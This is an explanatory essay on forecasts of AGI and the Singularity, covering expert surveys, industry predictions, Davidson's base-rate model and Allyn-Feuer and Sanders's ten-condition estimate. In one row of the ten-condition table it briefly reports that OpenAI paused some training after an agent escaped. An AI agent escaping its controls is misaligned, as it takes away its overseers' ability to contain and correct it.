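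The AI 2027 team moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), slightly earlier in mid-2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, writing in November that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". It is reasonable for him to change his mind, but he can't take credit for both the original date and the doubts in between. In *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider with no ties to the team also grades the scenario, which is a useful check on the team's grading of its own work.

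Verdicts on such forecasts can go out of date within weeks. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, rated AI revenue well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. It cited spring figures of roughly $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The scorecard leaves open Aschenbrenner's main forecast, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

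### Radiologists and driverless taxis

Some well-known forecasts were much too fast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would end radiology as a profession within five years. Ten years later, projections still show the number of radiologists growing. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, which is the elasticity of demand that Quiggin wrote about. He had also based his view of the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and only read scans. Hinton says regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, so he was partly right about the technology.

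Driverless cars are the other standard example, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public record on them. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, most of them in the form "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired the tables of predictions with 19 still open. He doesn't expect five of those to come true before 2050.

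| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | not before 2025 | Waymo was in five in 2025 and plans to reach ten in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | would need a fivefold expansion in 2027 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | not before 2027 | under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps old people wash, get out of bed and so on | not before 2028 | no reliable demonstration of even one of these tasks |
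| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | not before 2022, but by 2026 | both companies have paused their flights |
| A city bans human drivers from a large area | not before 2027, but by 2031 | no city seems close |

Brooks has a very good record of predicting that things would not happen yet, and when he made these predictions people told him he was far too pessimistic. But "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2100 or never, so it is much easier to get right than a date. Where he also gave a latest date, as he did for the tourist flights, he was too optimistic. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic" too.

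Brooks also scores himself generously on taxis. In 2018 he wrote that no driverless service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco seems to have disproved this already, but Brooks replies that its cars aren't truly driverless, since remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way. The distinction matters for the cost of the service, but few passengers would draw it. In his yearly scorecard for 1 January, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, he names the rate of human intervention as the key measure for the next ten years.

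Brooks's caution worked less well for software. He expected the popular press to be announcing the end of the era of deep learning, the use of large neural networks, by 2020, when that era had hardly begun. Marcus has a similar record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 as correct, and his first prediction for 2026 is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. But like Caplan with his winning bets, Marcus missed the big change, which in his case was in mathematics.

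The closest forecasters on software and mathematics were therefore the company leaders and *AI 2027*, while Brooks was closest on machines that have to move around among people. It is less clear how far to trust any of them about later dates. The tournament review found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected powerful AI soon predicted that single year about as well as people who expected it late. Forecasting even one year ahead is hard. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33, or 48%, as full hits.

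### Asking thousands of researchers for a date

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table takes the numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

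| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date barely moved in six years, then moved 17 years earlier in little more than two years. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because the forecast should already include any progress they expect. Together with the record on mathematics, three moves in the same direction suggest that the researchers have been slow to catch up with AI's progress, though three such moves could easily be chance, and the later surveys also drew on more conferences. The newest answers are almost two years old, because AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026.

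A much earlier poll produced a similar date, but for an easier milestone. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported even odds by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by more than all the AI progress since 2016 has. AI Impacts asked some respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable. In 2023 the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence. In 2024 it was 2098, a gap of 56 years. The two forecasts can't both be right, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not people let them. AI Impacts doesn't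 know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people who picture a surgeon or a priest think of obstacles that don't occur to them when they read the word "task".

We can learn much less from the surveys about whether the event will ever happen. People answering the 2023 question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart explain. This excludes wars and probably lasting bans, the sort of thing Chalmers calls a defeater. The analysis can also exclude the possibility that the event never happens. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the analyst fits a continuous curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. An ordinary probability distribution over dates adds up to 100%, so unless the analyst reserves some probability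 for "never", Ben, who gave the Singularity a 50% chance of ever happening, is counted as certain that it will happen.

A smaller poll, of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026, did offer "never" as an answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that four respondents (3.9%) thought AGI could not be built. About 22% thought it existed already, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. On superintelligence, 13% said it might take more than 25 years.

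Hardly anyone in this group thought AGI was impossible, but the rest were not necessarily certain it would arrive. Just over half thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough, and nobody can guarantee one by a given date.

### An 80% chance this century

The Forecasting Research Institute separated "if" from "when" in its panel of April and May 2026. As *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets out, it defined AGI as a system on the market that meets two conditions:

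1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The panel first estimated the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Members then estimated the date, assuming it happens this century. The median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

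The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it isn't the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, although people often quote it that way. Multiplying the two answers, as in the formula from the first section, gives a rough estimate of what the experts believe overall.

| By | If AGI comes this century | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
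| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. This is only an approximation because it multiplies group medians, and the people who gave low chances may also have given late dates. The remaining 20% includes both "never" and "in the twenty-second century", so it doesn't show how many experts would reject the inevitability claim outright. But the median expert is clearly not certain that AGI will arrive this century.

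The panel's answers may already be out of date, because the survey closed in May, four months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Its members also expected too little progress on a related measure, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. They expected eight hours by 2030. If the length keeps doubling every seven months, the pace METR measured in 2025 at a 50% success rate, it will reach eight hours early in 2027.

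The panel asks members to predict one another's verdicts because no one else is likely to settle whether AGI exists. This led to a mistake in its first report, which said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a finding Wladawsky-Berger repeated. The question had asked what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. An expert who is sure that 23% of colleagues will pick it is also sure that most will not, so the answer can't be read as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

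### Shorter dates from inside the industry

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, which is about when Kurzweil expects it. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. On 25 November, according to the news site Digg, Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

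Legg's figure is very different from the panel's 20% by 2039. Some of the gap must come from the word "minimal", since a system could match an ordinary person at most mental tasks long before it beat nine out of ten professionals in every office job. The Cybernews poll shows how much the definition matters. It required only that AI handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and more than a fifth of respondents thought AI had already met that standard. The rest of the gap between Legg and the panel is a real disagreement, which the next few years should settle.

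Company leaders have an incentive to give early dates, which appeal to investors and recruits. But they have also seen unreleased models, and over the past 18 months their forecasts were better than those of people with no commercial stake. It makes more sense to look for bias in their forecasts and correct it, as Todd did by extending six months to as much as 18, than to ignore them.

Safety researchers have a different incentive, since early dates make their warnings more urgent. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but reports that most such researchers expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. They are a small circle, so when several become alarmed in the same month, they may be reacting to one another as well as to new evidence. The new evidence here was METR's report on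 Anthropic, from which the company had redacted the most important data.

Large surveys don't rely on a small circle of people, but they have other problems. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to its 2024 survey, and about 10% answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part, which would make the forecast dates too early. But staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because they now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from, and their absence would push the dates too late. Nobody knows which effect is larger, though the surveys' misses so far, especially the one on mathematics, suggest that the dates are too late.

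### From test scores to a changed world

Nearly all the forecasts that turned out too low were about scores, solved problems and sales. The cautious forecasters have a better record on how much people's lives would change, which is what matters for the Singularity. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political writer Richard Hanania separates predictions about AI's progress from predictions about its effects. He thinks those who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption "even more puzzling". One possible explanation is that a test contains only tasks someone has already written down, with a way to check the result, while a job also includes noticing what needs doing, remembering last month's mistakes and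 being responsible for the outcome. This is partly why the radiologists Hinton expected AI to replace kept their jobs.

Another answer is that adoption takes time. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be capable of doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives even odds that it will then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, a delay he calls the diffusion gap. Together, these estimates put widespread automation of office work sometime in the 2040s. He bases the gap partly on personal computers, which took about 20 years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in them. AI has spread faster so far, and very capable AI might help companies adopt it, so ten years could be too long.

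Economists also expect large but recognisable changes. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which American growth rose, in the fastest scenarios, to levels last seen around the Second World War, with fewer people in work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closest to asking about the Singularity itself. It used forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale of technological importance, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts thought AI would most likely be at level 8 in 2040. On average, they gave it a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, while the superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025. The superforecasters, who had been the most surprised by AI's progress,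 raised theirs about twice as much as the experts.

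## Estimating the chance from base rates

People answering a survey use everything they know about AI to estimate a date. Base rates provide a check that requires almost none of that knowledge. By most definitions the Singularity has never happened, so forecasters have to use the base rate of something else. The most careful attempt is about AGI, which many accounts place shortly before the Singularity.

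### Treating each year as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked when an imagined person who had been in isolation since 1956, the year AI research began as a field, should expect AGI. Every year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what the machines can do. In his model, which Epoch AI has explained in a set of diagrams, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success.

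The simplest way to estimate such a chance is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the example of predicting the next sunrise knowing only that the sun has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. If each year without AGI counts as a failure, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

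Davidson thinks this is too high. Before any research had begun, Laplace's rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that fast. He therefore started from a lower first-year chance, 1/N, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of failing in every one of the next m years is

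(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × ... × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1).

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success within those m years is

m / (N − 1 + n + m).

By the end of 2026 the record is 70 failures, unless AGI already exists, as about a fifth of researchers told Cybernews. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in the 19 years to 2045 is 19/388, or about 5%. Laplace's rule, where N = 2, gives 19/90, or about 21%.

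Davidson used four reference classes to choose N. The third column of the table applies the formula to his numbers, with 70 failures.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by 2045 | Relevance, in his view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | at least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | at least 0.6%; 5%; 14% | highest |
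| Technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 10% | weak |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 9% | moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 7% | lowest |

For the first class, he listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he set his cautious estimate well below what the list implied. He used the second class to check the method. If researchers are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, the formula predicts far more inventions than anyone expects.

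He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak. The 1/300 figure gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by the amount of research or computing raised this to 8% and 15% respectively, because both were growing quickly. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He said the 2036 estimate should fall to 4.6% if no one had built AGI by 2025. For comparison, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave AGI an 80% chance this century.

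One objection to the formula is that it makes the first year of AI research the most likely one for success, when each advance builds on earlier ones. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must finish several parts, some of them in order. The yearly chance then starts very low, but after a few decades it comes within a factor of two of the simple model, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many parts remain, and there may be only one. The choice of N changes the estimate far more than adding these parts does.

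The past failures lower the estimate only slightly. With N = 300, seventy of them reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2045 must therefore be relying on a belief that the work would take many centuries, which they could have held in 1956, rather than on the long record of disappointment. Starting the count earlier also makes little difference if years of slow technological change count for less. People have tried to save themselves labour since ancient times, and counting every year since 5000 BC as a full failed attempt cuts the 4% estimate for 2036 to 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of those years, and giving them correspondingly less weight brings the estimate to about 3%.

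### A formula that cannot say "never"

As m grows, m/(N − 1 + n + m) approaches 1, whatever N is. With N = 300 and 70 failures, AGI has even odds of arriving within 369 years and a 90% chance within about 3,300. The model treats the yearly chance of success as some unknown number above zero, and any chance above zero leads to success eventually if people keep trying. So "when, not if" is built into the formula from the start. The probability would also approach 1 for the philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold.

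To leave the question open, a forecaster has to set aside some probability, q, for AGI being impossible. If it is possible, the chance of seeing n failures is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is impossible then rises to

q / (q + (1 − q) × (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)).

The table starts from q = 10% and updates on the same 70 failures.

| First-year chance | By 2045, if AGI is possible | AGI is impossible | By 2045, overall | Ever, overall |
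|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.7% | 11% | 1.6% | 89% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 12% | 4% | 88% |
| 1/100 | 10% | 16% | 8% | 84% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 21% | 89% | 2% | 11% |

Laplace's rule gives the highest chance of AGI by 2045 if AGI is certainly possible, but a lower chance than N = 300 if there is some doubt. This is because someone who expected success almost at once would find 70 failures so surprising that impossibility became the best explanation, while someone who expected a search of several centuries would learn hardly anything from them.

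Both people have seen the same record, but one gives AGI an 88% chance of ever arriving and the other 11%, entirely because they held different beliefs before the first trial. The starting value of q matters just as much. If q starts at 50% and N is 300, it rises only to 55%, and if q starts at zero, like Ana's in the first section, no number of failures will raise it. Davidson gave impossibility a starting weight of 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one. He admits that he chose these weights by intuition, and this method has no better way of choosing them.

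### If research ends first

Even if AGI is possible, AI research may end before producing it. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that research ends for good, through extinction or a ban that never fails. If B = N − 1 + n, the chance that success comes in the j-th year from now is B/((B + j − 1)(B + j)). The chance that AGI ever arrives is the sum, over all future years, of this chance multiplied by (1 − h)^j, the chance that research has lasted that long.

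With N = 300 and 70 failures, the total is about 60% if h is 0.1% and about 18% if h is 1%. Allowing for the 12% chance that AGI is impossible lowers these to about 52% and 16%. Nobody knows the right value of h, and it could change over time, just as the risk of a ban collapsing could. But the plain formula ignores these yearly risks, and even small ones add up over a search that may take centuries.

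Research could also continue but stop growing. In one version of his estimate, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total research ever done as a trial, so trials become rarer once the number of researchers levels off. If that number grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, there is still a 41% chance that AGI has not arrived after 1.2 million years, which is too high to call its arrival a matter of "when".

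### Two earlier jumps in growth

AGI is only a possible cause of the Singularity. The best-known reference class for the Singularity itself comes from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he described history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article, he wrote that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The jump to farming made growth roughly 250 times as fast, and the jump to industry made it another 60 times as fast.

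He wrote that after another jump of similar size, the world economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months, but either range would qualify as a Singularity under almost any definition. He thinks machines that matched people in most mental work would be enough to cause such a jump.

Hanson estimated the date of the next economic jump by counting how many times the economy doubled before earlier ones. The hunting economy doubled nine times before the jump to farming, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times when he wrote, so the next jump looked overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans, and if the industrial economy also doubles 16 times, the jump comes around 2075. Other versions of the calculation in his paper give dates from 1963 to 2162.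 He also tested his models on data up to 1900. One forecast a 35-fold increase in output over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he preferred forecast only a 22-fold increase because it put the full arrival of the industrial economy forty years too late. He concluded that dates were harder to estimate than growth rates.

The base rate depends greatly on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. Two jumps in growth in two million years average one per million years, which makes the chance of another by 2045 about 0.002%. If we count doublings instead, there have been two jumps in 26, and at the present pace the chance is about 10%. Doublings are the more sensible unit because a larger economy tries out more new ideas, but two events are still far too few for a reliable rate. In Davidson's report on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy drew the more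 modest conclusion from the same history that even people who distrust every detailed model should give another acceleration some probability, because growth has sped up before.

None of this helps much in judging whether the Singularity will happen. Hanson made his forecast conditional on faster growth being possible, and he accepted that the economy might be approaching a fundamental limit.

### Conjectures, fusion power and failed prophecies

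The mathematical conjectures have the best data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* examined conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that half were settled within about 117 years. That corresponds to a yearly chance of 1/169, which the table above rounds to 1/170. At that rate, 37% of conjectures would still be open after 167 years, the age of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge and Claude proved it, so it was not unusual for it to stay open that long. The list may be biased, because people remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and very hard ones may be more famous.

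This base rate no longer holds because of AI. A rate measured before a new tool exists is a poor guide to what happens after it arrives. Mathematicians were already talking of a phase transition in August, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and Noga Alon of Princeton said that AI models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November. At the old rate, solving 200 problems in three months would require about 136,000 open problems. Many of the solved problems were less famous than those on Wikipedia, but that can't explain such a large gap.

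Conjectures also show that the answer to a long-open question can be no. In July 2026 Alpöge used AI to show that the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a certain kind of mathematical map can be reversed, is false. Fortune (2026) explains that his example meets the conjecture's condition at every point but sends three different starting points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Counting how quickly mathematicians settle such questions doesn't help predict which way the answers will go.

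Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is a closer match in one respect because working examples of both exist in nature, in the sun and the brain. With N = 300, the formula gives fusion power about the same 5% chance by 2045, since physicists have been working on it for only slightly longer. Fusion shows that a feasible technology can remain unfinished for generations. But a half-finished fusion plant has no electricity to sell, whereas AI companies earn billions from systems that fall short of AGI and spend the money on better ones.

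We learn very little about machines by classing the Singularity with prophecies of a coming Messiah or the end of the world, as sceptics sometimes do. Davidson considered whether his method would assign too high a probability to such events, and thinks it would not if people chose the inputs sensibly. People have waited for them much longer than for the Singularity, no scientific field is working on them with growing resources, and the chance that they are impossible deserves a much higher starting weight. After 2,000 years without such an event, even Laplace's rule gives less than a 1% chance of it happening in the next 19, and a 10% prior that it is impossible rises above 99%.

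Alchemists were right that lead could be turned into gold. Physicists have done it in particle accelerators, though only in tiny amounts and at a cost far above the gold's value. But the alchemists were wrong about nearly everything else, including what they would gain from it.

### Multiplying ten conditions

The opposite method is to list everything that has to happen. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method. It was written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Neither Sanders nor Allyn-Feuer was hostile to AI. Sanders worked at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They set a demanding standard, AI and robots that do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, and split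 it into ten conditions. They estimated the probability of each condition assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

The last column of the table is an illustration of how a generous reader might revise their numbers in late 2026.

| Condition | 2023 estimate | Position in late 2026 | Generous revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | research mathematics, but no continual learning on the job | 90% |
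| AGI learns faster than people | 40% | fast in mathematics and programming, slow in physical skills | 80% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | cheap for many tasks, unproven for whole jobs | 60% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | no reliable demonstration of basic care for old people | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | hundreds of billions of dollars of investment | 70% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | companies propose limits, but development continues | 70% |
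| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | OpenAI paused some training after an agent escaped | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | none so far | 75% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | none so far | 92% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | none so far | 96% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | | **about 8%** |

The revisions for war, pandemics and depressions account only for the time that has passed. If the risk is constant, a 70% chance of avoiding such an event for the whole period rises to about 75% once the first fifth has passed without one.

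The 16% for running costs lowered the total the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, which is 5,000 to 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure. They also expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. That limit still looks reasonable, since the doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning chips works out at about 140-fold. Their figure for the brain now looks too high as a guide to what AI needs, because machines have overtaken mathematicians on existing chips, with far less hardware than matching a brain would take on this estimate.

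Multiplying the probabilities of so many steps tends to produce a low answer whatever the subject. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each give 11% overall, and few people feel comfortable giving any single condition a 98% chance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say it would be unfair if it overlooked alternative routes or failed to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier steps had succeeded. They believe they have avoided both mistakes.

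The second mistake is very hard to avoid. Suppose AGI turns out to need either little computing or a great deal, with even odds. Low running costs and sufficient chips each have a 90% chance if it needs little, and a 5% chance if it needs a lot. Each condition therefore has a 47.5% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 23%. The true chance of both is 41%, because low running costs are strong evidence that AGI needs little computing. To get the right answer, a forecaster would have to raise the second condition's chance to 86% after assuming the first is met, and most people would probably not adjust that far.

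Davidson gives an extreme example of the same error. Suppose AGI has 1,000 independent parts and researchers have finished 997. If the parts are independent, finishing the 997 gives no evidence about the last three, which researchers have worked on for 64 years without success. Laplace's rule then gives only a 0.8% chance that all three will be finished in the next 16 years. Anyone watching the project would expect the last three to be finished much sooner.

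A list of alternative routes, like Vinge's, can mislead in the other direction, by making the outcome seem too likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deserve credit for publishing each number so that readers can substitute their own. They also argue that regulation and war become more likely as AGI approaches, which is a useful correction to forecasts that extrapolate from test scores.

Their standard also requires much more than an intelligence explosion would need to begin. AI could automate AI research without cheap robots, and while costing far more than $25 an hour. Dropping those two conditions raises the revised total from 8% to about 21%. Even the original 0.4% was an estimate about when AGI would arrive. Both of them thought it likely in the end, and most of their obstacles would delay it without ruling it out.

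### How much weight base rates still deserve

Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point, to be revised with other evidence. He compared it to forecasting an iPhone's release from the intervals between past releases, which is useful until Apple announces the date. The person in isolation since 1956 would not know that machines can talk, write software or prove theorems, and these abilities are most of the relevant evidence today.

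Direct evidence can change these estimates considerably. Suppose someone thinks AI's results in 2026 were 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2045 as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the 5% from N = 300 to 51%. Starting from 1.7% gives 26%, and starting from 10% gives 69%. The base rate still matters, but even the lowest of these results is above the 21% that Laplace's rule gave with no direct evidence.

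The factor of 20 is a judgement, and people have misjudged such evidence before, as early researchers did with chess. The evidence now is much broader, covering hundreds of mathematical problems as well as programming and ordinary language, but it is weaker on robots and on learning from experience.

Chess also shows that direct evidence can give a precise year when there is a single agreed scale and a known target on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly extrapolated that one would overtake Kasparov in 1997. AGI has no such scale or target, so direct evidence can show that it is probably much closer than the formula suggests but can't give a precise year.

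It also makes the chance that AGI is impossible much lower than the 10% Davidson allowed. Research could still end first, and that risk may rise if the prospect of AGI makes war or a strict ban more likely, but a shorter wait leaves less time for either to happen. With a 1% yearly chance that research ends for good, the formula with N = 300 gave AGI only an 18% chance of ever arriving, because the wait was so long. If researchers would otherwise reach AGI in ten years, the same yearly risk leaves a 90% chance that they get there.
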